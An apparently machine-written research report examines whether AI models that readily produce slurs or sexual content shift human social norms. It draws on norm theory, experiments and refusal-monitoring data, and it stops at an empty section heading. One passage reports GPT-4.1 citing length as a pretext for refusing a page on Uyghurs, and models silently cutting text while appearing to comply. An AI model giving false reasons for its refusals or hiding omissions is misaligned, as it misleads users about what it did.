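# How Permissive AI Outputs Might Change Social Norms About Acceptable Content

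## The question and the kinds of social norm it involves

A permissive AI model readily produces text or images that other models, or many people, treat as off limits, such as sexual material or insults aimed at an ethnic group. This content can hurt the person it depicts or insults. A separate question is whether a model's readiness to produce it also changes what people accept from one another.

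A university student who wants something funny for a group chat asks a chatbot for jokes built around an ethnic slur. The chatbot immediately writes ten, with no warning. The student had half expected a refusal and may now conclude that jokes like these are normal, that many people ask for them, or that few people would mind. The student might then post the jokes, or laugh when someone else posts some. If enough members of the chat went through the same steps, their sense of what they can say there could change without anyone arguing for it.

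Stated generally, the hypothesis has four links:

1. Models behave in a pattern that users notice, producing some kinds of content readily and refusing others.
2. Users infer from the pattern what other people do or approve of.
3. Those beliefs change what users say, share or tolerate among people.
4. Enough users change for the norm itself to move.

Each step in this chain can happen without leading to the next. The student may notice that the chatbot writes slurs and blame careless engineering. Or the student may come to believe that slurs are common but still dislike them too much to post one. Or the student may post one, meet disapproving silence and never do it again, which means the existing norm was enforced. No study so far has followed the whole chain from a permissive model to a changed norm, so the available evidence covers only separate steps. Sorting that evidence requires a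 fairly exact definition of a norm.

### Bicchieri's four conditions

Defining a social norm as whatever most people do has two problems. First, it includes habits that don't depend on what others do. Most people brush their teeth every morning and would continue if everybody else stopped. Second, when a norm forbids something, there is usually no behavior to observe. A chat without slurs may have a norm against them, or its members may never have thought of using one.

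The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri therefore looks to beliefs and preferences. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), names four conditions for a social norm: contingency, empirical expectations, normative expectations and conditional preferences. The book's opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, spells them out for a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. For the rule "no slurs in this chat", they come to this:

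- Contingency: a member knows that the rule exists and that it applies in the chat.
- Empirical expectations: the member believes that enough of the others keep to it.
- Normative expectations: the member believes that enough of the others think everyone ought to keep to it. In a stronger version, the others may also reward those who comply or punish those who do not.
- Conditional preference: the member prefers to keep to the rule, provided that both expectations hold.

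The definition separates a norm that exists from a norm that people follow. A norm exists when enough people know the rule and have the conditional preference. They follow it only when enough of them also believe that the others comply and expect compliance, so a norm can survive while hardly anyone obeys it. This distinction matters for the hypothesis about AI because a permissive model would affect expectations first. Members of the chat might start posting slurs because they thought everyone did, then stop when they learned they were wrong. Their underlying preference would not have changed.

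How many others count as "enough" varies from person to person. One student might drop all restraint after seeing two slurs, while another might do so only when half the chat has joined in. Each person acts on their belief about whether the threshold has been met, even if that belief is wrong. People also look to their reference group, those whose conduct and opinions matter to them when they follow the norm. A belief about the general public or a chatbot's users has little effect on a person's conduct unless they extend it to their reference group.

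According to Bicchieri, people may comply with a norm because they fear punishment, want to please others, or find others' expectations reasonable. The first two motives are much weaker when nobody can tell who did what, so norms in an anonymous forum depend largely on people who accept them as reasonable.

Privacy is a further complication, and it is important for AI because people mostly use chatbots alone. *The Rules We Live By* conjectures that norms about private behaviour may outlast other norms because nobody directly observes compliance, but may decay very quickly once the extent of deviance becomes public knowledge. Bicchieri's example is a norm against premarital sex, where people judge compliance by visible consequences such as teenage pregnancy. If couples take precautions, the norm can seem widely followed long after most of them have stopped obeying it.

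### Why a norm can give way suddenly

The account has a simple mathematical core. Bicchieri starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Write a player's own choice first and the other player's second. A player who cares only about material gain ranks the outcomes

DC > CC > DD > CD

and defects whatever the other does. Both players reason this way and both end up with DD, which each of them likes less than CC. The group chat has something of this structure if each member would enjoy the cheap laugh from a slur but would rather belong to a chat where nobody used them.

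A norm of cooperation changes the ranking for those who follow it:

CC > DD > DC > CD

Each player now does best by matching what the other does, so the game has two stable outcomes (equilibria), one in which both keep the norm and one in which both break it. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. A follower of the norm can't be sure that the other player is also a follower, so they assign this a probability *p* and cooperate if *p* is high enough. In repeated experiments with games of this kind, cooperation starts high and falls steeply as soon as some players defect. Bicchieri interprets this fall as followers lowering *p*. The worry about permissive models is that their output might lower *p* even if no one in the group has defected.

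Not every norm about content fits the game. For example, it is hard to say what collective loss a norm against adults reading erotica prevents. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) addresses the same difficulty with the killing of women for family honour, which clearly rests on a norm but solves no social dilemma. Its broader definition suits contested content better, because it requires only the two kinds of expectation and the conditional preference, and nothing about the original game.

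### Descriptive norms, conventions and moral rules

Bicchieri uses the term "descriptive norm" only for a pattern that people want to follow solely because others follow it, without feeling that anyone expects them to. Fashion is the standard example. Most women who took up the miniskirt in the 1960s did so once it seemed that enough others had. It can be enough for a critical mass to appear to exist, and *The Rules We Live By* adds that a small, vocal minority or a celebrity's endorsement may create that appearance.

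A convention also depends on what others do, but here everyone gains from doing the same thing. For example, traders on an exchange floor use agreed hand signals to buy and sell. A trader who ignores the signals loses the deal, but the other traders don't treat it as a moral wrong.

A moral rule, unlike a social norm, applies regardless of what other people do. Bicchieri's 2014 chapter illustrates this with excuses. Someone with unpaid dues can reasonably say that nobody else pays, but a soldier who took part in an atrocity can't expect to be excused because the whole unit did it. Legal rules differ from both because a state makes them and attaches formal penalties.

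A single group chat can contain all of these. One student uses a slur because it has become the group's slang, much as they would pick up a fashion. Another avoids it because the others avoid it and would think badly of anyone who used it, so for that student the rule is a social norm. A third would never use it in any company, so for that student the rule is a moral one. The symbol members add to mark a joke is a convention.

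If the content were a sexual image of a classmate, made and shared without the classmate's consent, rather than a slur, many people would refuse to pass it on even if everyone they knew was doing so. Learning that a model readily makes such images, or that other students do, should make no difference to them. The hypothesis therefore applies most where people hold a rule conditionally and least where they hold it as a moral rule. Bicchieri insists that a person's attitude to a rule makes it social or moral, so the same rule can be social for one classmate and moral for another, and nobody can tell which from the content alone. She also concedes that moral commitments can erode where people see violence every day and most of those around them condone it. Finding out how many people hold the rule about classmates' images unconditionally requires asking and testing them.

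### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists use a looser vocabulary. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguish descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve or disapprove of. Their definition of a descriptive norm does not require conditional preferences, so it covers far more than Bicchieri's fashions and fads. The rest of this report uses "descriptive norm" in this looser sense, to mean what people in a group are believed to commonly do. Injunctive norms, as people perceive them, correspond closely to Bicchieri's normative expectations.

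Cialdini and colleagues tested the distinction on littering, which nearly everyone disapproves of but many people do. In their first experiment, 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital garage found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. The experimenters had either cleaned the floor or scattered litter on it. Overall, 41% of visitors dropped the handbill in the littered garage, compared with 11% in the clean one. Some visitors had first seen an accomplice walk past and throw a handbill on the ground, which drew attention to the state of the floor. Among them, the figures were 54% and 6%. Among those who saw the accomplice only walk past, they were 32% and 14%.

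The accomplice was there partly to test whether drivers were ignoring norms and only weighing harm, since one more scrap does little damage on a filthy floor. If only harm mattered, seeing someone litter a clean floor should have made others more willing to litter it too. Instead, the littering rate fell from 14% to 6%, though the drop was too small to be statistically reliable. A second experiment, on a path in an amusement park, found a similar drop, from 18% on a clean path to 10% on a path with a single handbill, which was also not significant. A later replication, described in FORRT's open textbook chapter *Social Norms*, confirmed that dirty surroundings matter, so that broad effect looks solid, but it cast doubt on the drop by finding that even one piece of litter can lead people to litter more.

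The garage is a fair model for the second and third links of the chain in one respect, because drivers acted differently after seeing only traces that strangers had left. But the experimenters recorded what drivers did, not what they believed about other people, so the belief in the middle of the chain remains an inference. A model's output is also a less certain sign of what people do than litter on a floor, which is direct evidence that somebody littered.

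The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011, revised 2023) describes a 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao using the dictator game, in which one player decides alone how to split a sum of money with another. Some players learned what earlier players had done, some learned what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some learned both. Either kind of information affected choices when it was given alone or when the two agreed. When they conflicted, only the information about what others had done had an effect. If this carries over to speech, a user who comes to think that slurs are common might become more willing to use them, even while knowing that most people disapprove. But the result may well not carry over, because sharing money with a stranger in a laboratory is very different from insulting someone in front of friends.

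### When a group misjudges itself

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group misjudge what most of the others think. *The Rules We Live By* gives the example of landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. Every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

Bicchieri explains how such an error starts and persists. People look to their reference group for clues about what is appropriate, but they can see only conduct or its consequences, not private opinion. Fear of ridicule or exclusion stops them from speaking frankly. Each person knows that their own compliance is partly for show but takes everyone else's as real support for the norm. So each conforms, which gives the others more misleading evidence. For example, every member of a chat might wince at the slurs but post a laughing face.

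Telling people the truth may not end it. They have to believe the correction and expect others to act on it, because the first person to do so still risks punishment. Bicchieri points to information campaigns, public declarations and common pledges as ways to meet both needs.

Permissive models could either reduce pluralistic ignorance or create it. Where people privately tolerate some kind of content but wrongly suppose that everyone else condemns it, as the landlords did with unmarried couples, a model that readily produces it could bring their beliefs closer to the truth. Where most people privately object, the same behaviour could lead each of them to think wrongly that they are alone. To tell which has happened, one needs to know what people privately think as well as how perceived norms have shifted.

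Philosophers also disagree about whether a mistaken belief can sustain a norm. Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood (2013), whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets beside Bicchieri's, hold that a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members really hold the matching attitudes and a significant proportion know this. If a chatbot led the students to believe, wrongly, that nobody in the chat minded slurs, the norm against slurs would weaken on either account. But a false, general belief that everyone expects crude jokes could support a new norm in its place only on Bicchieri's account, because hardly anyone would hold the attitude that Brennan and colleagues require.

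Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects more fundamentally to defining norms through individuals' attitudes and preferences at all, using Bicchieri's theory as the example. If Lawless is right, asking individuals about their beliefs captures only part of a norm. It would still show whether those beliefs had changed, which is what the second link of the chain concerns.

### How researchers measure a norm

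The direct way to measure personal attitudes, empirical expectations and normative expectations is to ask about each separately. A survey on slurs in student chats might first ask whether the respondent thinks posting one is acceptable. This measures the personal attitude, which is what someone thinks is right, whatever others do or think. It might then ask how many out of a hundred students there have posted a slur in the past month, which measures the empirical expectation, and how many out of a hundred think that one should not, which measures the normative expectation. A survey that asks only about acceptability misses both expectations. The omission can be serious, because Bicchieri predicts that people will act on the normative expectation when it conflicts with their personal attitude.

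To establish the conditional preference, researchers have to change what people expect and see whether their behavior changes, because none of these questions does so. Bicchieri and Xiao did this by giving players different information about earlier players.

Survey respondents usually have no money riding on their answers, and they may shade them to look good or report their own view when asked about other people's. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised a way around this in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013). They describe a situation to respondents, list the possible actions and ask how socially appropriate each one is, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Respondents are paid for matching the ratings that others give, so their own opinion earns them nothing unless it is the common one. This makes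 the task a coordination game, and the shared norm is the obvious thing to coordinate on.

The ratings then go into a simple model of choice. The value of an action *a* to a person is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the action brings and V is the value the person puts on that money. N(a) is the collective rating of the action, between −1 and 1, and γ is the weight that the person gives to doing what others consider appropriate. Someone with γ = 0 simply takes the money. Krupka and Weber collected ratings from one set of people and used them to predict the choices of another set in several versions of the dictator game. Small changes in how the game presented the options altered the ratings, and choices changed to match. On their estimates, people would give up roughly $5 to take an appropriate action over an inappropriate one.

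Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) gave the task to dictators, recipients and uninvolved third parties in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a follow-up with the same main title. They found the ratings stable across roles, although respondents with a stake in the outcome might have been expected to skew them in their own favour.

The Krupka-Weber task is designed to measure what respondents expect others to answer, so it can't show what they believe themselves. A respondent who sees nothing wrong with an act but expects the others to condemn it will rate it as inappropriate to earn the payment. Under pluralistic ignorance, the task therefore records people's shared mistake about what others think. The payment also rewards any answer on which people can converge, including an official rule that everyone knows but few follow. The choice of group to match matters too, since students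 guessing how other students will rate a slur may answer differently from students guessing how the country at large will rate it.

To test the hypothesis about AI, researchers would do best to collect the paid ratings and also ask people directly about their own attitudes, both before and after they use a permissive model. If only the ratings changed, the model would have changed what people think others accept, but not what they accept themselves.

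## What a model's output can tell a user about other people

People estimate a norm from the evidence they encounter, and a chatbot can shift that estimate only if users treat its output as evidence about other people. *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* (Tankard and Paluck, 2016) sorts such evidence into three sources: the behaviour of individuals, summary information about a group, and signals from institutions. For the student with the group chat, a friend posting a slur is individual behaviour, a survey showing that most students object to slurs is summary information, and a university rule against them is an institutional signal. People notice only some of this evidence, so the norms they perceive rarely match what those around them do.

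*Engineering social change using social norms* (Prentice and Paluck, 2020) describes a perceived norm as a hypothesis that people repeatedly test against what they see. A hotel guest who reads that other guests reuse their towels will notice whether a roommate hangs theirs up and whether the housekeeping cart is piled with used ones. A message about a norm therefore has the most influence when people can hardly check it. The paper's example is the home energy report, which tells a household how its energy use compares with that of similar neighbours. These reports cut energy use, and the effect outlasts the reports, because people have almost no other way of knowing how much energy their neighbours use.

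People's private requests to chatbots are about as hard for others to observe as their electricity use. The student can scroll up to see whether friends post slurs, but has little chance of finding out whether they generate erotica. If Prentice and Paluck's reasoning applies to AI, a model's behaviour should influence beliefs about how others use AI alone more than beliefs about what people say in front of each other.

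### An echo, a trace or a company's decision

A chatbot's reply does not belong neatly to any of Tankard and Paluck's sources, and a user could take it in several ways.

One way to read a model's output is as a summary of what people write. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes models this way, using Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous "they" whose opinions everyone repeats. The summary can be distorted, because the same study found that models overestimate how common the main opinion is within a subgroup. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) also treats models as aggregators of opinion, on the working assumption that training makes a model represent the average contributor to its data. That average contributor may be a poor guide to what the student's friends think.

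Models can summarise norms very well when asked. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate the average ratings 555 Americans gave for how appropriate it is to do things like curse, flirt or read in settings like a bus, a church or a job interview. GPT-4.5 came closer to the averages than any of the 555 people did, and three models from later in 2025 beat at least 96% of them. Some estimates were oddly far off. For example, on a scale from 0 to 9, GPT-4.5 put reading in church at 2.7, while the human average was 6.4.

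But the student asked for ten jokes, not for how other students would rate a slur. A model may write the jokes even if it could accurately report that most people would find them offensive, so its compliance is not a summary of other people's opinions.

The student might instead infer from the jokes that other users often ask for slurs, since the chatbot produces them so quickly and fluently. The jokes would then be evidence of how individuals behave, like litter on a garage floor. This inference is weak, because a model can write fluently about things no user has ever requested, and in a private chat the student sees only their own requests.

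There are better grounds for reading the output as a company's decision, since developers do make rules about what their models will produce. The wording of a refusal can support or weaken this reading. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusals, separates those that give no reason, those that refer to what the model is allowed to do, and those that refer to harm, illegality or impropriety. The student learns about a rule from "I'm not permitted to write that", whereas "That would demean people" is a claim about what one ought to do, which the student could more easily extend to what others think. Models usually give no reason when they comply, so the student has to guess whose standards the jokes meet. The student may also form beliefs only about models, not about other people. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way a model responded strongly shaped what users thought models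 should do.

### When a company's signal reaches the public

Institutions can shift norms quickly because authorities change people's assumptions about what everyone else thinks, according to a New Yorker article on Paluck's work (2018). Influential radio stations did this in Rwanda when they urged listeners to join killing squads. An AI company probably doesn't have this kind of authority. Tankard and Paluck define institutions as "entities that organize, govern or educate a group", and an AI company governs how people use its product but does not govern students or their friends. Nadler (2017) similarly argues that law influences people through the groups they belong to and seldom acts on isolated individuals.

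In *The source is the message*, Constantino, Pianta and colleagues (2021) tested whether an institution's statement changes what people believe about other groups. They gave American participants a short statement of commitment to climate action from a coalition of businesses, state governments or climate research institutions. A control group read no statement. The 3,627 people in the final sample then estimated how willing various groups were to act on climate change. The business statement raised their estimate for businesses by 0.7 on an index built from seven-point questions, but not their estimate for the American public, which changed by −0.07, well within chance. The state governments' statement raised the estimate for the public by only 0.1, perhaps because voters elect state governments but not business coalitions.

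None of the statements changed what participants thought others approved of, what they themselves believed, or how much they gave to environmental causes. Similarly, users may learn from a permissive model what AI companies tolerate without changing their view of other people. AI could have a larger effect, though, because participants read only one statement of about 220 words, whereas some people use a chatbot every day.

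### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when a user could learn about their peers from a model's reply. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a user is thinking of sharing some content and believes that either 60% of their peers accept it (H) or only 20% do (L). The user considers both equally likely, so the expected share is 40%. The user also believes that developers give some weight to public opinion, so that a model would comply with probability 0.8 if H were true and 0.4 if L were true.

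The model complies. The probability of H is now

P(H | compliance) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 2/3

and the expected share rises to 2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 20%, or about 47%. After a refusal it would have been

P(H | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1/4

and the expected share would have fallen to 30%. The refusal has the larger effect because it is three times as likely under L as under H, while compliance is only twice as likely under H as under L.

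Now suppose that this user will share the content only if they expect at least 45% of peers to accept it. They hold back before asking the model and share after it complies. Someone with a threshold of 60% holds back in either case, and someone with a threshold of 35% would have shared without asking and stops only after a refusal. A modest change in belief can thus change conduct sharply, but only among people whose thresholds are close to their current estimate. Bicchieri and Dimant (2019), in *Nudging with Care*, point out that a belief about what is common or approved affects conduct only in people whose preferences depend on it. A change in that belief would therefore not affect a user who would never share the content.

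The result depends on the gap between 0.8 and 0.4. If compliance were equally likely in both cases, the estimate would stay at 40%. A very permissive model comes close to this. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, compliance raises the estimate only to 41%, while a refusal lowers it to 30%. A careful reasoner should therefore learn very little about other people from what such a model produces, and much more from its rare refusals. This is a problem for the hypothesis, which implies that the most permissive models have the greatest effect.

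How much the output changes a user's beliefs also depends on what they already know. Someone who gives H a probability of only 5%, because they know their friends well, starts with an expected share of 22%, which rises to about 24% after the model complies. The output can change beliefs more when they are about strangers, or about conduct that friends keep private.

Real users may be less careful. If the user in the example asks twice and treats the second compliance as fresh evidence, the estimate rises to 52%, even though the same model applied the same policy both times. Several chatbots could mislead in the same way. Baronchelli (2024), in *Shaping new norms for AI*, warns that institutions such as universities and publishers often copy whichever acts first or has the most prestige. If AI companies do the same, five chatbots that write the same joke may provide little more evidence than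 one.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that people relied too much on a panel of AIs when its members agreed, and that a single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform. The 348 participants predicted strangers' incomes, reoffending or interest in a second date with advice from one or more AIs. The AIs in a panel were decision trees drawn from a single trained model. Like the dissenting AI, one chatbot that refuses might weaken the impression left by several that comply. But the predictions had right answers, and people may respond differently when AIs agree about whether a slur is funny.

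### Obedience and profit

Many users may believe that a chatbot does whatever anyone tells it to. They would expect it to comply whatever their peers think, so they learn nothing about their peers when it does. This objection is serious, but it applies less to users who have met refusals and know that models don't obey everyone. The student half expected a refusal, so getting the ten jokes was informative. The objection still largely holds for users who have only dealt with a very permissive model.

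A refusal may also tell a user little about other people. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) suggests that people may take an occasional refusal as caution and repeated refusals as a sign that the system is incompetent. A student who blames a refusal on a clumsy filter learns nothing from it about classmates. The same paper notes that researchers have paid little attention to how often users encounter refusals, so nobody knows how many it takes before users see incompetence instead of caution.

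Users may also attribute permissiveness to money or politics. A company might allow sexual content to attract subscribers, or slurs because its owner dislikes moderation. Users who assume a commercial motive can still infer that some people want the content, since the company couldn't profit from it otherwise, but customers can want things in private that they would condemn in public. Users who assume a political motive learn less about other people, and may even draw the opposite conclusion. If the student thinks the company permits slurs precisely because most people object to them, he or she will take the model's compliance as a sign that people disapprove.

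Some users may not think about motives at all. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) draws on research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less self-interested than human ones, and argues that users can easily take a model's advice as neutral reason or a consensus. This weakens the objection for advice, but less so for jokes, because a chatbot that writes jokes on request isn't advising anyone.

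### Private chats and public posts

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A private reply can't create common knowledge. The student may conclude from it that slurs are acceptable, but has no reason to suppose that the others in the chat have received the same kind of reply, and the student will face their reaction.

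On Bicchieri's account, a person can act without common knowledge. The student needs only their own expectations about the others, which can change in private and can be wrong. The student also knows that other people use the same chatbot and may assume that it treats them the same way. But a student who posts a slur because of a private reply risks a bad reaction and may stop after the first one. Privacy therefore makes a coordinated change less likely, though individual students may still post slurs.

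Posting the output in public changes what people can learn from it. If the student sees slur jokes from a chatbot on a social media feed, the student learns that a real person asked for them and was willing to be seen with them. The student may also see how many people approved, and everybody who sees the post knows that others can see it too. This shared visibility matters because, as Bueno de Mesquita and Shadmehr (2023) describe, people who want to conform but are unsure of each other's motives give public information more weight than its accuracy warrants, since it helps them predict what everyone else will do.

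An election result is a purer case of such information because it adds up many private opinions. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) presents a model in which observers use such public signals to infer what others believe. In the paper's experiments, news that made anti-immigrant views seem more popular changed people's public behavior but not their private behavior. A feed provides no comparable count of opinions. A few enthusiasts can fill it with AI images in an afternoon, and someone who judges opinion by the number of posts will overestimate how many people share the enthusiasts' tastes.

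Baronchelli cites experiments in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn an established convention. Those minorities really did act differently, but if expectations drive conduct, as Bicchieri holds, a minority that only looks that large could have some of the same effect. Public posts, unlike private chats, are also open to public disapproval. Onlookers who see many angry replies to an AI image learn that the norm against such images is still in force, and the student may learn more from the replies than from the image.

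### Whether a machine can stand in for a group

People look to their reference group when they decide what is acceptable, and a chatbot is not a member of that group. This alone does not rule out the hypothesis, because evidence about a group can come from outside it. A student can learn about classmates from a survey, for example. But to learn about them from a chatbot's output, the student needs a reason to think the output reflects those classmates in particular, and a chatbot built for the general public gives very little reason to think so.

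Some researchers have asked whether AIs can act as a social group. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss social issues with one, three or five AI agents that presented the same arguments. Several agents shifted opinions more than a single agent did and created more pressure to agree, and some participants described wanting to fit in. Five agents were no more persuasive than three and pushed more people away from the agents' position.

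In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2025), 29 participants talked with five agents about giving to a children's charity. The agents' profiles matched some participants' ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and differed from those of the rest. Participants with matching agents rated giving as more common (6.2 against 5.3) and more expected (6.5 against 5.4). Their average donation rose from $0.23 to $1.04, while the other group's rose from $0.16 to $0.38. One participant felt that they should give if others were giving.

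These results show that people can feel pressure from agents they know to be artificial. It is less clear whether the results apply to beliefs about real people, because Feng and colleagues asked about norms within the group, and the group's other members were the agents. The sample was also very small, and the agents argued for giving as well as supporting it. Tsuchiya and Baba's review of earlier work found that pressure to conform is generally weaker with machines than with people, though it grows when robots look or act more human. An ordinary chatbot writing ten jokes for one student lacks the multiple agents and shared identity that produced these effects.

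### Cues that work without reflection

The Bayesian user draws conclusions about peers from a model's reply. Most people probably don't do this, at least not consciously, and Bicchieri's theory allows for that. She distinguishes two routes to behaviour. On the deliberational route, people weigh the consequences of their options, which they tend to do when the stakes are high or they will have to answer for their choice. On the heuristic route, they follow default rules stored in memory, and norms are among these rules.

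On the heuristic route, a person in a new situation looks for cues, matches the situation to ones they remember, sorts it into a category and follows that category's rule. This can happen in a fraction of a second and outside awareness. Small details may decide which rule comes to mind. Bicchieri mentions beach posters in Italy that ask sailors not to pollute "your" sea, while Swedish appeals speak of "our" environment. The authorities in each country apparently expected a different word to encourage the same restraint.

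A chatbot's manner could serve as such a cue. Ten jokes in a breezy tone may make the exchange feel like banter among close friends, where crude humour is acceptable, while a warning before the jokes may make it feel more like a classroom. After the breezy version, the student could post a joke without forming any opinion about how many people in the chat would mind. This also partly answers the obedience objection, because a student who would say that chatbots write anything for anyone might still respond to the tone.

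Bicchieri offers the matching process as a conjecture. If it is right, it limits what a chatbot could do, because a cue works through resemblance between situations. Typing to a chatbot resembles typing in a group chat far more than talking to a grandmother at dinner, so any effect should be strongest online. Other cues also compete with the chatbot. When the student opens the group chat, they can see friends' earlier messages, which are evidence about the people whose reaction matters.

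Automatic conformity is harder to measure because people who conform this way may have no conclusion about their peers to report. Bicchieri addresses this by treating the beliefs and preferences behind such conformity as dispositions that become apparent when something challenges them. A researcher could ask the student what they would do if everyone in the chat turned out to object. If the student would stop, their willingness to post depended on the others, even if they had never thought about it.

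### Persuasion, desensitisation and ease of access

A permissive model could also change what people post without giving them any information about one another, and researchers need to distinguish such effects from norm signalling. If signalling is at work, users' estimates of what their peers do or approve of should change before their own attitudes, which may not change at all. The effect should be larger when users think the model could have refused, larger still when they also know little about their peers, and smaller when they see reliable figures on what those peers think.

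Persuasion changes personal attitudes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), researchers prompted a chatbot to shift people's judgments of particular moral scenarios. A student persuaded that slurs are harmless would still think so after learning that everyone else objected, and would be more willing to use them both in private and in public. Persuasion should also depend on the strength of the arguments, and a list of jokes alone contains no arguments.

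Desensitisation means that people react less strongly to something after repeated exposure to it. It should increase with the amount of exposure, regardless of who made the content or whether the maker had any choice. The student would wince less at the hundredth slur than at the first, whether it came from a chatbot, a film or a friend. People can also become familiar with the AI itself, which is a related but milder process. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How competent and useful participants found the AI, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether the chatbot had personal information to use. However, everyone in the study used AI, so some of the change could have come from answering similar questions every day. The ratings were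 also of the AI, so they are weak evidence of what people accept from each other.

A simple experiment could help distinguish these processes. All participants would read the same ten jokes. One group would learn that the chatbot writes whatever anyone asks for, and the other that it turns down requests most people would find offensive. If norm signalling is at work, the second group should think more of their peers accept such jokes than the first group does. Desensitisation would not produce this difference, because both groups read the same jokes, and persuasion would not either, because neither group read an argument.

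Easier access to offensive jokes can lead people to post more of them even if nobody's views have changed. A student who has always wanted to post slur jokes but couldn't think of any can now get ten in a few seconds. More jokes will appear in the chat, mostly from people who already wanted to post them, and the number should fall again if the tool disappears. But the other members see only the jokes, so they may conclude that the group has become more tolerant when jokes have only become easier to produce.

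## What deployed models produce and refuse, and what their makers allow

A user can learn about other people from a chatbot's refusals only if the refusals follow some pattern. If the student's chatbot wrote the slur jokes on Monday and refused on Tuesday, or a rival chatbot refused all week, the student would have good reason to think chatbots are erratic but would learn little about classmates.

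### Where a model's limits come from

Developers train a model to decline some requests, mostly by rewarding the kinds of answer they want, and written rules guide this training. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Companies also run filters, separate programs that check a user's request or the model's answer and can block either. Settings then change the limits for particular users. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* puts OpenAI's own rules first in the order of authority, followed by the instructions of a business that builds an app on its models, then those of the user. The same model can therefore be stricter in one app than in another.

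According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025), an answer appears in ChatGPT only if the model writes it and the filter lets it through. When the researchers ran encyclopedia articles through OpenAI's filter, it flagged a passage on Joe Biden's family because of the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. Since users see only the outcome, someone whose request fails at the filter might conclude that Biden is a forbidden topic.

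### One summer of monitoring

Dai and colleagues built a system, AI Watchman, to track how refusals differ between companies and change over time. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of polling subjects and 20 more that Chinese censors often suppress. About every two weeks from July to September 2025, the system asked several models to repeat the text of each page and counted explicit refusals and error messages. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's filter every week.

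| System | Share of all pages refused | Share refused on topics sensitive in China | Category refused most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 3.9% | 4.9% | US political figures |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.2% | 0.4% | Politics and government |
| OpenAI's filter | 2.4% | 5.2% | Topics sensitive in China |
| DeepSeek, in English | 2.5% | 31.4% | Topics sensitive in China |
| DeepSeek, in Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | Topics sensitive in China |

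The overall refusal rates are low because Wikipedia articles rarely contain anything that companies forbid, but companies differ on particular topics. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, refused to repeat nearly a third of the pages on subjects sensitive in China, while GPT-5 repeated almost all of them. Chinese law requires AI companies' output to reflect "core socialist values", so a user in Beijing learns something about the state's rules from these refusals but very little about what other people there consider acceptable.

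GPT-5's lower refusal rate fits OpenAI's announcement that it would refuse less than earlier models, but the drop from GPT-4.1 may not mean that GPT-5 is more permissive about content. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals included the length of the text as a reason, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. Excluding those refusals, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of pages and GPT-5 about 1.1%. In some cases, though, length may not have been the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs on the grounds that it was too long, but the records show more than 380 cases in which it repeated longer pages.

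Refusal rates also changed within weeks, without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%. The category was so small that this increase came from just two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion reached 30% a few days later.

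Because models answer partly at random, Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 some requests a hundred times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular rounds. The change on abortion therefore looks real, but a single reply to a borderline request is partly chance. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion medication that same week, but Dai and colleagues treat any connection as speculation.

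Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the pages, or 5.6%. DeepSeek did the same with seven pages in English. DeepSeek's users therefore saw a more consistent pattern than OpenAI's, though on these topics the pattern mostly concerned politics.

This is good evidence that limits differ and change, but weak evidence about erotica or slurs, because Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia to avoid sexual content and swearing unrelated to the issue. They also excluded from their rates refusals in which a model appears to comply but replaces or removes part of the text. Users may not notice the change and may take what remains as the model's full answer.

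### Requests for harmful and hateful content

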